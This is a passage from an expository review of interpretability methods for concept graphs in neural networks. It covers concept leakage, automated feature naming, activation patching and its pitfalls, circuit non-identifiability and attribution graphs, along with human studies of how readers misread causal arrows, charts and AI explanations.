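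In medicine, leakage could make a doctor's corrections dangerous. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the network stores a clue about spread in the score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also erases the clue, and the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to grade.

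But a low leakage score doesn't make a concept graph correct. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the leakage of four kinds of concept model. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and an energy-based design called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM scored this low only because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts. Its nodes may measure the concepts they are named after, but edges from them to the class would not describe how the model predicts it.

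Almudévar and colleagues try to remove leakage during training. They add a penalty that pulls each score towards a value determined by the concept label alone, for example 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Any variation among pictures with the same label then costs the network something. To measure the leakage that remains, they calculate how much the scores reveal about properties that were not on the list of concepts. These are the results with the strongest penalty:

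| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary → repaired | Class accuracy, ordinary → repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple coloured shapes | 18.1% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 30.1% |
| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% → 17.6% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| Bird species | 3.8% → 2.4% | 77.6% → 73.5% |

In the first row, the network had to name an object's shape from concepts that are poor predictors of shape. The ordinary network was always right, so its nodes must have contained more information than the named concepts. The repaired network's poor accuracy is therefore a better measure of what those concepts can predict. The repair hardly worked on CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information is difficult on datasets with highly varied pictures.

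*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a network that uses nothing else will be inaccurate. The paper recommends letting the extra information through but keeping it separate from the part of the network that changes when someone corrects a concept. To encourage this, training also penalises wrong class predictions made after the network's concept values are replaced with the true ones.

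In the main test, a bird classifier with 22 named nodes and 500 unnamed ones was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model that used only the 22 concepts. The two models recognised the concepts about equally well. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five nodes with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two training runs of the model without leakage (4.5).

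This is good evidence that the two models' final layers used the named nodes in similar ways. It doesn't show that each node responded only to its concept. A graph of the 22 named nodes would leave out whatever raised the accuracy by 26 points. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and the less accurate model would not explain any more. That is reasonable if the graph includes one node for the 500 unnamed ones, as a path diagram includes a disturbance.

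### Names written by a language model

Features from a sparse autoencoder have no names during training. There are often tens of thousands of them, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers usually give the job to a language model. They collect texts on which a feature is active, mark where it is active, and ask the model for a short description. Then they test the description, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, explain three ways of doing so:

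- In simulation, a language model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on each word, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- In detection, it uses the description to pick out the texts on which the feature is active.
- In fuzzing, it sees texts with some words marked and judges whether the feature is really active on those words.

Heap and colleagues asked whether high scores on these tests show that a network has learned something. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which can't produce sensible text. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE. As a control, they used trained models but gave each word a new random code every time it appeared.

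On the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower, so the tests can sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones. But a high average score can't by itself show that an SAE has found something the network learned.

The descriptions of the random networks' features may have been accurate. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on "river", which "the word river" describes accurately. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this explanation when they measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in random networks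 still responded to only one word or a few. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained networks, and they recommend running the same tests on random networks as a routine check.

Even a perfect score is limited evidence for a node in a concept graph. Joshi and colleagues class it as evidence of association, because it shows that the description predicts when the feature is active. It does not show that the feature affects the output. If two properties nearly always occur together, it may not even show which one the feature responds to.

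### A node called "stripes"

Suppose a feature in an animal classifier responds both to stripes and to the savanna:

activation = 0.6 × stripes + 0.4 × savanna

Stripes and savanna are each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the zebra score includes 2 × the feature's activation. The photographs with the highest activation all show zebras on the savanna. Given these photographs, a language model labels the feature "stripes".

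The name "stripes" would do well in an automatic test. Suppose that of 1,000 test photographs, 90 contain both stripes and savanna, 10 only stripes, 10 only savanna, and 890 neither, and that the feature is active in the 110 that contain at least one of the two. Someone who picked every photograph with stripes would find 100 of the 110 and pick no others, for an AUC of about 0.95. The name "savanna" would get the same score, because 100 of the 110 also contain savanna.

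A researcher now ablates the feature in photographs of zebras on the savanna. The zebra score falls by 2, so the researcher draws an edge of 2 from "stripes" to "zebra". This is the correct effect of switching off the feature in those photographs, but not the effect of removing the stripes. Editing the stripes out of a photograph and leaving the background alone would reduce the activation to 0.4 and the feature's contribution to the zebra score by only 1.2. Replacing the savanna with concrete would reduce that contribution by the other 0.8. More ablations on the same photographs would not reveal the mistake, because setting the feature to 0 removes both contributions.

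To expose the mistake, the researcher needs photographs in which stripes and savanna come apart:

| Photograph | Activation | Fall in zebra score after ablation | Fall if the feature responded only to stripes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zebra on the savanna | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Zebra on bare concrete | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Striped shirt indoors | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Lion on the savanna | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
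| Horse in a stable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lion is the most useful test, because a feature for stripes should not be active on it at all. The zebra on concrete is less decisive, since a sceptic could attribute the lower activation to poor light or a bad angle. The shirt tests a different name, "zebra", which would fit the first two photographs equally well, but a feature for zebras should not be active on the shirt.

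Even the lion example leaves some doubt, because dry grass is full of thin parallel lines, and a feature that really responds to stripes might be active on the grass behind the lion. A photograph of a lion on bare savanna soil would help to separate the two explanations.

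## What experiments inside the network can settle

A researcher can learn what a feature responds to by showing the network new photographs, but has to change activations while the network runs to find out how the feature affects the output. Social scientists have no equivalent experiment, and they have argued about whether one would make sense.

### Direct and indirect effects

The number on an arrow in a path diagram is meant to be a direct effect, which is how much one variable changes when its cause goes up and everything between them stays the same. Freedman doubted that anyone could carry out such an intervention. In his diagram, Z affects X, and both affect Y. To measure the direct effect of Z on Y, an experimenter would have to raise Z while holding X fixed, but according to the diagram raising Z also raises X, so Freedman called the intervention "self-contradictory". The only way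 he could see to keep X fixed was for the disturbance in the equation for X to fall by exactly the right amount, and he asked how that could be consistent with the assumption that disturbances are independent of the causes.

Pearl answered that intervening to fix X at 1 replaces the equation that normally determines X with the equation X = 1. The equation for Y stays the same, and X no longer has to rise with Z. Pearl complained that none of the 11 commentators on Freedman's article had noticed this.

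Pearl illustrates the answer with a student called Joe. Extra help raises Joe's exam score directly (coefficient 0.7) and also raises his study time (0.5), which in turn raises the score (0.4). Joe had 0.5 units of help, studied for 1 unit of time and scored 1.5. To work out what he would have scored with twice the study time, Pearl first solves for Joe's disturbances, which are 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for study time and 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75 for the exam. Pearl then replaces the equation for study time with "study time = 2" and calculates a score of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.90.

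This removes the contradiction, but nobody can rerun Joe's term to check the 1.90, which depends on the diagram and its coefficients. In a neural network, a researcher can replace the equation literally. Suppose one unit computes b = 3a and the class score is 2a + b. Four runs are enough to separate the effects:

| Run | a | b | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise a and let b respond | 1 | 3 | 5 |
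| Raise a and hold b at 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Leave a at 0 and give b the value from the second run | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The total effect of a is 5, of which 2 is direct and 3 runs through b. The researcher holds b at 0 by adding a line of code that overwrites its value, 3a, with 0.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the score is a plain sum. If the score were 2a + b + ab, the direct effect would still be 2 and the indirect effect 3, but the total would be 8. The remaining 3 appears only when a and b change together. Pearl therefore distinguishes how much of the rise the route through b is sufficient to produce from how much it is necessary for. The route is sufficient for a rise of 3 but necessary for 6, because holding b at 0 cuts the total from 8 to 2. A drawing with one number on the route can show only one of these values. If the score were ab, the direct and indirect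 effects would both be 0 and the total effect would be 3.

### Ablation and activation patching

Activation patching works like ablation, but it overwrites an activation with the value from another run, as in the last row of the table. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a language model that knows where famous landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of one component.
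2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", which it would normally complete with "Rome".
3. During this second run, overwrite the component's activations with the saved ones, and let the later layers compute with them.

If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where the landmark is. In path analysis terms, the experiment measures the indirect effect that changing the landmark has through that one component. The two prompts are otherwise the same, so the result doesn't depend on what the component does for grammar or sentence structure. Ablating the component to 0 would remove those functions too.

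Patching one component leaves every other route unchanged. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) patched activations in an early layer of a small language model, using two film reviews that differ in two words, an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the other word's activations still reached the later layers. Patching every position in a layer has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input, because everything that reaches the output passes through that layer.

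Redundancy causes a more serious error, as it did in the network that computed a + b − ab. If the score is max(a, b) and both concepts have an activation of 1, ablating either one alone leaves the score at 1, but ablating both lowers it to 0.

Testing every pair would reveal this, but a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and three redundant components would escape even that search. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proposes a cheaper solution, which is to combine two kinds of intervention. One starts from a normal run and damages a component. The other starts from a damaged run and restores a component. For concepts that are either 0 or 1, the results are:

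| Score | Both on, then switch a off | Both off, then switch a on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| max(a, b): either is enough | No change | Rises by 1 |
| min(a, b): both are needed | Falls by 1 | No change |
| a + b: each adds its share | Falls by 1 | Rises by 1 |

Each intervention alone misses one of the three cases, but together they distinguish all three. Restoring one component at a time also works when three or more components are redundant.

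### Activations that no input produces

An edit can create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. Suppose a and b are equal on every photograph, and the score is

s = a + 5 × relu(a − b)

On real photographs the relu term is always 0, so the score is just a. If a researcher sets b to 0 while a is 1, the score jumps from 1 to 6. The graph would then have an edge of −5 from b, its strongest. This number correctly predicts the effect of the edit, but no photograph produces that jump. Patching doesn't remove the problem, because a value of 0 for b is normal in photographs without the concept but never occurs together with a = 1.

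The risk grows when researchers search for what to patch. Concepts often correspond to directions in activation space, so researchers may patch one direction within a component and leave the rest unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds that direction by training, adjusting it until patching along it produces the output the researchers want.

Makelov and colleagues showed how such a direction can mislead, using a network with three hidden units. On input x, the units have activations (x, 0, x), and the output is

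y = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

so the network just copies its input. The first unit has no influence on the output. They call it disconnected. The second unit could change the output but is 0 on every input, so they call it dormant. The third does all the work. This is what happens when a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5:

| What the researcher patches | Activations afterwards | Output |
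| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the last direction, the diagonal of the first two units, makes the network behave as if its input had been 5, although patching either unit alone doesn't change the output. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs. Patching along the diagonal splits that difference across both units, adding 2 to each, and the second unit's weight of 2 turns its share into 4 at the output. The third unit, which normally carries the input, keeps its old value.

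They found what looked like the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to somebody, and it should answer "Mary". The researchers patched in activations from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, trying to make the model answer "John". They measured how much of the model's lead for "Mary" each patch removed, where 100% wipes out the lead:

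| What the researchers patched | MLP units in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction that DAS learned | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP units are one block of calculation inside the layer, and the residual stream is the running total that passes from each layer to the next. Patching the learned direction in the MLP block removed almost half the lead, but patching the whole block slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when they removed the part of it that isn't passed on to later layers. Makelov and colleagues concluded that this patch worked mainly by activating a dormant route. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect in the same test, and they accepted it as genuine.

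Other researchers had found that editing a single fact in a language model can succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can create a dormant route in the same way as a patch, which would explain why it succeeds.

### The reply, and what came after it

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test of removing the disconnected part to the third unit of the small network, which alone carries the input to the output. Patching along the part connected to the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raised the output from 1 to only 1.8, whereas patching the whole unit raises it to 5. They argued that this test would classify even the genuine direction as an illusion.

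The 1.8 depends on the length of the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define patching with a vector of length 1. At that length, the same direction gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, because the network's single output reads from only one direction. This small network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues say in a footnote that their labels are artificial in this network, since rotating the axes makes the misleading direction and the third unit swap roles. In GPT-2, they add, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

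Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the patch in the MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, while the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, because three components that each removed half the lead would together change the answer. That is a fair point about components in general, but it doesn't make the 46.7% more trustworthy when the whole block scores −8%.

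The underlying disagreement is about what a patch is for. Wu and colleagues want to find structure that gives control over the model, and they consider a dormant route an interesting discovery. Makelov and colleagues want to know which route the model takes on ordinary sentences, and a patch that works through a dormant route can mislead them about that even when it gives control over the model.

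In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz returned to the odd fact that patching part of a set of activations can have more effect than patching all of it. They prove that if one splits the activations into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching everything, as long as the changes are small enough to ignore curvature. Under that condition, a part can have more effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In GPT-2's MLP block, patching the learned direction had an effect of +46.7%, and patching the whole block had an effect of −8%. If this rule held exactly there, patching everything else in the block would have an effect of about −55%.

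The excess comes mostly from how researchers train the direction. DAS usually rewards a larger effect without limit, so it finds a direction that leaves out whatever counteracts that effect. On the film reviews, patching this direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire review. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Inside the networks, ordinary DAS also found effects in places where patching all the activations had no significant effect, mostly by changing what the model attended to.

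This lets researchers run a simple check without taking a position on dormant routes. If a concept-to-class edge comes from patching a learned direction, they can also patch all the activations at the same place and report both numbers. If the edge is 3 but the layer's total effect is 1, the edge is mostly a product of the search for that direction.

### Many circuits, many readings

The experiments described so far each concern one edge. Researchers often want a whole explanation, such as a small circuit (a part of the network that does the job alone) or an algorithm that the network follows. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation. They used networks so small that a computer could try every possible circuit.

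Their first network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler steps compute this function. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

The researchers first deleted units and connections in every possible combination and ran what remained as its own network. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. For each circuit, they listed the logical operations, such as "and" or "or", that each unit could be performing, given its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings, for a total of more than 45,000.

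They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced those units' activations with activations from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms in this network. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways to match them to the units.

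As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

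Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a unit that has no effect, because the search tried every combination of parts. Others may reflect real redundancy. If a score is max(a, b) and the two concepts always occur together, a circuit with only a and a circuit with only b both give the right answers, and a researcher who reports both has learned something true about the network. The two algorithms are harder to explain in either of these ways, because they passed the intervention tests and describe different intermediate steps.

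Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help, because they see no clear reason why one extra unit should disqualify an otherwise good candidate. They suggest requiring evidence that the parts left out of an explanation make no difference, or accepting several explanations if each is good enough for a practical purpose. Their networks are tiny, and they acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but they think someone would have to show why the problem should disappear. Until then, the sensible course is to name the alternatives that the evidence can't exclude, as Joshi and colleagues proposed.

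### When any mapping is allowed

Matching an algorithm to a network requires a mapping, a rule that translates activations into the algorithm's intermediate steps. In most studies the mapping is linear, so each step corresponds to some directions in activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it.

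The theorem has five assumptions: the possible inputs can be counted, as texts and digital images can; no layer loses information about the input; for every layer and every possible output, some set of activations in that layer leads to that output; the order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the layers; and the network solves the task.

An unrestricted mapping could recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, find activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer, and write those in. Every intervention would then turn out as the algorithm predicts, because the mapping had computed the answer. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a mapping from limited examples.

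Their experiments suggest that such a mapping can be easy to learn. They trained flexible mappings for language models on the same kind of sentence about two people and a gift, then tested them on sentences not used in training. The score reached 100% for models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. They could also match the algorithm to two small trained models that fail at the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

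Linear mappings were more informative. They came close to a perfect score only after the model had finished training, so a high score depended on something the model had learned. Nodes in concept graphs are usually units or directions, so the theorem doesn't make the graphs meaningless. But their meaning depends on the assumption that the network stores its concepts linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. Running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, as Heap and colleagues recommend for feature names, is a good way to check whether a mapping is too flexible.

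### How well attribution graphs predict interventions

Researchers can check an attribution graph's predictions by intervening on the model. The graph's edges describe a simplified copy of the model, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that the copy may use different mechanisms from the original. Without the corrections they add for each prompt, their largest copy of an 18-layer model matched the original's next-word choice in only about half of their test cases. The corrected copy agrees with the original on that prompt but may diverge as soon as somebody changes an activation. Besides the rank correlation of 0.72 on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues report that interventions were "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations.

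In June 2026, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reported a larger test, on 300 conversations. For each of the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, it changed the feature at the start of the edge and measured the change in the input to the feature at the other end. The edge and the effect had the same sign almost every time overall, and in at least 95% of cases in every graph. Their sizes also agreed substantially.

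That is good evidence that a strong edge shows the correct direction of an effect. It doesn't cover the weak edges, which are far more numerous and whose signs are easier to get wrong. It also tests only one step at a time, but a route from a concept to the output may pass through several edges, and small errors can accumulate.

Deleting edges tests many of them at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) did this with graphs of individual units, using sentences where a verb has to agree with its subject. It ranked the edges by each of three attribution methods and kept only the strongest. With the best method, about a tenth of the candidate edges reproduced more than 80% of the behaviour. The ranking was therefore useful, although a tenth was still around 100,000 edges. A good result for the group also doesn't confirm the attribution score of any single edge.

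In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) judged interventions by the finished images. They built attribution graphs for the image generator FLUX.1, changed some of the features, and had people compare the images from before and after without knowing which was which. In one experiment, they tried to overcome the generator's tendency to give an object a particular colour. Changing features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing only the feature the graph was meant to explain. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen because they were active together.

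The comparison with co-activation is especially useful because it shows that the attribution edges contained information about effects that co-occurrence edges lacked. Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find hypotheses worth testing, so the cases were not a random sample. But they say they kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, before they knew whether the intervention would work, which makes the successes more convincing.

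All of these studies reran a real model, whereas the fidelity score for the learned graph of GPT-2 features was calculated without doing so. Together they support using a strong attribution edge to choose which intervention to try and to predict the probable direction of its effect. They give weaker support for concluding that an edge of 0.8 has twice the effect of an edge of 0.4.

How closely such numbers track effects also depends on how curved the network's calculation is. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) raised each input of a trained network by one standard deviation and compared the change in the network's predictions with edges based on derivatives. The two were highly correlated, and they agreed more closely when the data came from a linear system than a nonlinear one. The study describes interventions as the gold standard for causal relationships, but its interventions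 changed only the numbers fed to the network, not the system those numbers describe. The experiment is therefore evidence about the network's predictions and only indirectly about that system.

### Models that compute through their graph

Engineers can avoid much of this uncertainty by building the graph into the model. An ordinary concept bottleneck model builds in a graph with an arrow from every concept to the class and none between concepts. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2024) object in *Causal Concept Graph Models* that this graph is too simple. If a bottleneck model uses smoking and several health conditions to set an insurance premium, changing "smoking" leaves the health conditions as they were.

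Their design lets concepts affect one another as well as the class. The model first turns the input into a separate set of hidden numbers for each concept and class. It then predicts each concept or class from its own hidden numbers and from the concepts with arrows into it. When someone fixes a concept at a chosen value, the model drops the arrows into that concept and recalculates everything that depends on it. The model therefore carries out Pearl's replacement of an equation as part of its normal operation.

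The arrows between concepts are therefore facts about how the model computes its predictions. If no path of arrows leads from "striped" to "zebra", changing "striped" can't change the prediction for "zebra". Researchers don't have to infer this from correlations or check it with a simplified copy of the model.

The guarantee doesn't cover everything the model uses. The hidden numbers for "zebra" come from the photograph and feed into the prediction for "zebra" without passing through any other named concept. They act like the disturbance in a path diagram, except that they may contain a great deal of information about zebras. A model could in principle rely mostly on these numbers and hardly at all on its arrows. To find out, a researcher would have to hold the numbers fixed and measure how much the arrows contribute. A node's name may also be wrong, as in any other concept model.

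Dominici and colleagues report that their models, which have a readable causal structure, generalise as well as models without one. Correcting a wrong concept by hand also improved the predictions that came after it. So at least on their tasks, users did not have to give up accuracy for a model they can intervene on.

None of this makes the arrows true of the world, as an example from Dominici and colleagues shows. A model might predict heart attacks well by inferring smoking from lung cancer, and heart attacks from smoking. Its graph would have an arrow from "lung cancer" to "smoking", which would correctly describe the model. Setting "lung cancer" to "no" in the model would lower the predicted probability that the patient smokes, but curing a real patient's cancer would not change whether that person had ever smoked.

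## How people read the arrows and what authors should state

In a concept model, an arrow from "lung cancer" to "smoking" can describe the model correctly and still lead a reader to a false belief about patients. Psychologists and data visualisation researchers have tested how easily people make this kind of mistake, mostly with simpler pictures than concept graphs.

### Arrows on a drawing of a brake

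Heiser and Tversky (2006), in *Arrows in Comprehending and Producing Mechanical Diagrams*, gave students a drawing of a car brake, a bicycle pump or a pulley system and asked them to describe it. Of the 67 students who finished, 33 had drawings with arrows showing the order in which the parts operate, and 34 had the same drawings without arrows. Coders who did not know which version a student had seen split each description into its smallest statements. They classed "the brake fluid is liquid" as structural, for example, and "the brake fluid travels down the tube" as functional.

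| Average number of statements | With arrows | Without arrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | 2.24 | 1.26 |
| Structural | 0.52 | 1.65 |

These differences are large, about 0.8 and 0.9 standard deviations. Functional statements made up about 81% of all statements with arrows and 43% without. In a second experiment, 196 students read a description and sketched the system. Arrows appeared in 67% of the sketches based on a functional description and in 16% of those based on a structural one. People therefore use arrows much the same way when they draw as when they read.

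The students read the arrows correctly, because brake fluid does move the way the arrows point. The "functional" category includes plain motion as well as causes, and separating the two revealed no further differences. The experiment shows that arrows prompt people to explain how a thing works. If a researcher puts arrowheads on edges that record only co-occurrence, the same habit would probably lead readers to describe a mechanism that nobody has tested.

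### Bars, lines and dots

Most concept graphs also have numbers on their edges, and people readily infer causes from numbers. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) recruited 136 people online and showed them the same data as a two-bar chart, a line graph, a scatter plot and a short text. Some people were told the data described breakfasts and school grades, for instance, and others that it described use of the Internet Explorer browser and murder rates. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a causal statement, such as that students would get higher grades if they ate breakfast more often.

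| Form | Average agreement with the causal statement | Share who wrote a causal conclusion unprompted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two bars | 76.6 | 33.8% |
| Text | 71.3 | 39.0% |
| Line graph | 68.4 | 18.4% |
| Scatter plot | 67.3 | 20.6% |

Agreement was high for every form, although the data were only correlations. The form accounted for about 3% of the variation in the ratings after allowing for the other factors, while the plausibility of the causal link accounted for about 27%.

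Xiong and colleagues suspected that bars look causal because they reduce many data points to two averages. They tested this with 129 people, replacing the variable names with letters and sorting the data into 2, 8 or 16 groups. Average agreement was 84.8 with 2 groups, 83.0 with 8 and 63.7 with 16. Bars scored slightly lower than lines or dots in this experiment, so the grouping mattered more than the shape. An edge in a concept graph reduces the data further than any of these charts, turning thousands of photographs into one number and hiding all the exceptions. Readers may find it even more convincing for that reason, although Xiong and colleagues did not test how people interpret a single number.

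Some of the written answers show that knowing the slogan "correlation is not causation" does little to prevent people from misreading charts. One participant used it to argue that the two variables were not correlated, when the chart plainly showed that they were. Others rejected a chart because they read it as showing a causal link that they found absurd.

### What readers believed beforehand

Plausibility affected these ratings enough to be worth measuring separately. Wang, Borland and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, first asked 92 people to rate 56 pairs of variables without any chart. They answered questions of the form "How much will an increase in X cause an increase in Y?" on a scale from 1 to 5. For ice cream sales and shark attacks, 86 people chose 1, while 85 chose 4 or 5 for alcohol and liver disorders.

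The researchers then showed 229 other people charts of the same pairs, using invented data, and asked the same question. The strength of the association in each chart was unrelated to how plausible the pair was. For line graphs, their fitted equation for the rating is

rating = 0.91 + 0.56 × P + 1.74 × A − 0.14 × P × A

where P is the average rating that the pair received without a chart, and A is the strength of the association in the chart, from 0 (a flat line) to 1 (a steep one). A pair with P = 1 and the steepest line gets a predicted rating of 3.07. A pair with P = 4 and a flat line gets 3.15. So a plausible pair with no association in the chart and an implausible pair with the strongest association should seem about equally causal. The minus sign on the last term means that the chart had less influence when people already believed in the link.

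The equation accounts for only 17% of the variation in the ratings, so it describes average ratings but predicts individual readers' ratings poorly. The question also presupposed that X might cause Y, which could have raised all the ratings.

In *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people online to describe scatter plots in their own words. They chose plots that people could see as either a trend or a set of clusters, and put different labels on the same dots. Explicit causal language such as "leads to" appeared in 34% of the answers when the labels included at least one plausible causal pair, and in fewer than 3% when the labels were implausible.

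Ten more people talked through their reasoning in person. When variables they thought unrelated showed a strong pattern, they explained it away by suggesting hidden variables, biased samples or too little data. These are good objections to reading any scatter plot causally, but people readily accepted the patterns they expected and raised the objections mostly against surprising ones.

This is a bad habit to bring to a concept graph. A reader might accept an edge from "stripes" to "zebra" without asking how the researcher computed it, and dismiss an edge from "grass" to "zebra" as an accident of the data. But a classifier may well rely on grass, and discovering such reliance is one of the main reasons to draw the graph.

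Beliefs can also override the layout of a chart. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment with named variables, everyone who drew a causal conclusion treated the variable on the horizontal axis as the cause. Wang and colleagues swapped the axes in three charts, putting blood pressure on the horizontal axis and alcohol on the vertical one, and everyone still treated alcohol as the cause. This test used only one pair of variables, and readers might not ignore a reversed arrow so easily, because an arrowhead shows direction much more clearly than an axis does.

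### From an AI's prediction to advice about the world

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people mistake a fact about an AI model for a fact about the world. Participants imagined a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. For each of nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and expensive haircuts, they rated how well it went with a high salary and whether they would recommend that Tom try it to raise his salary.

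The first experiment divided 93 people into three groups. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The last group also received an explanation for each factor, such as that the AI would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

People who received the explanations gave significantly stronger recommendations than either of the other groups. But they did not think the factors were more strongly associated with high salaries than people who saw only the prediction did. The explanations therefore changed their advice to Tom without changing how well they thought the factors predicted salary. The effect was small: group membership accounted for about 3% of the variation.

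The second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first but warned half of each group. For people who received explanations, the warning said that the AI learns correlations, that correlated factors do not necessarily cause higher salaries, and that the same applies to the explanations. It weakened their recommendations to the level of people who had seen only the prediction, but these were still stronger than the recommendations of people who had heard nothing about AI. A similar warning made no significant difference among people who had seen only the prediction.

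Tešić and Hahn call the change in causal beliefs unjustified. That is a little strong, since a correlation found by an AI could be weak evidence of a cause. But the change is hard to defend for the office plant, and the explanations were only about what the AI would predict. The researchers also repeated the warning before the questions, so a caption that a reader sees once might help less.

### Counsellors in job centres

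People making real decisions may be more careful than volunteers advising an imaginary friend. A European public employment service tested a model that predicts who will remain unemployed for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, 156 counsellors in six job centres saw the model's assessment of each newly registered person and could keep it or replace it with their own. Counsellors in three randomly chosen centres also saw the six features that contributed most to the assessment according to SHAP, a widely used tool based on Shapley values.

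Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, measured the counsellors' confidence in their final assessments on a scale from 1 to 5. They inferred from the counsellors' assessments which features the counsellors considered important. Seeing the explanation raised confidence by 0.28 points more when it included at least four of those features than when it included none. The difference was only 0.03 points when the comparison was with explanations that included up to two.

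Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, then looked at college education, a feature on which the model and the counsellors disagreed. The model tended to raise the assessed risk of long-term unemployment for graduates, while counsellors tended to lower it. For 5,728 people whom the model had rated as high risk, the researchers compared the counsellors' final assessments with what later happened. Showing counsellors an explanation lowered their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points if it did not mention a college education and by 13.9 points if it did, a difference of 10.4 points (standard error 3.0).

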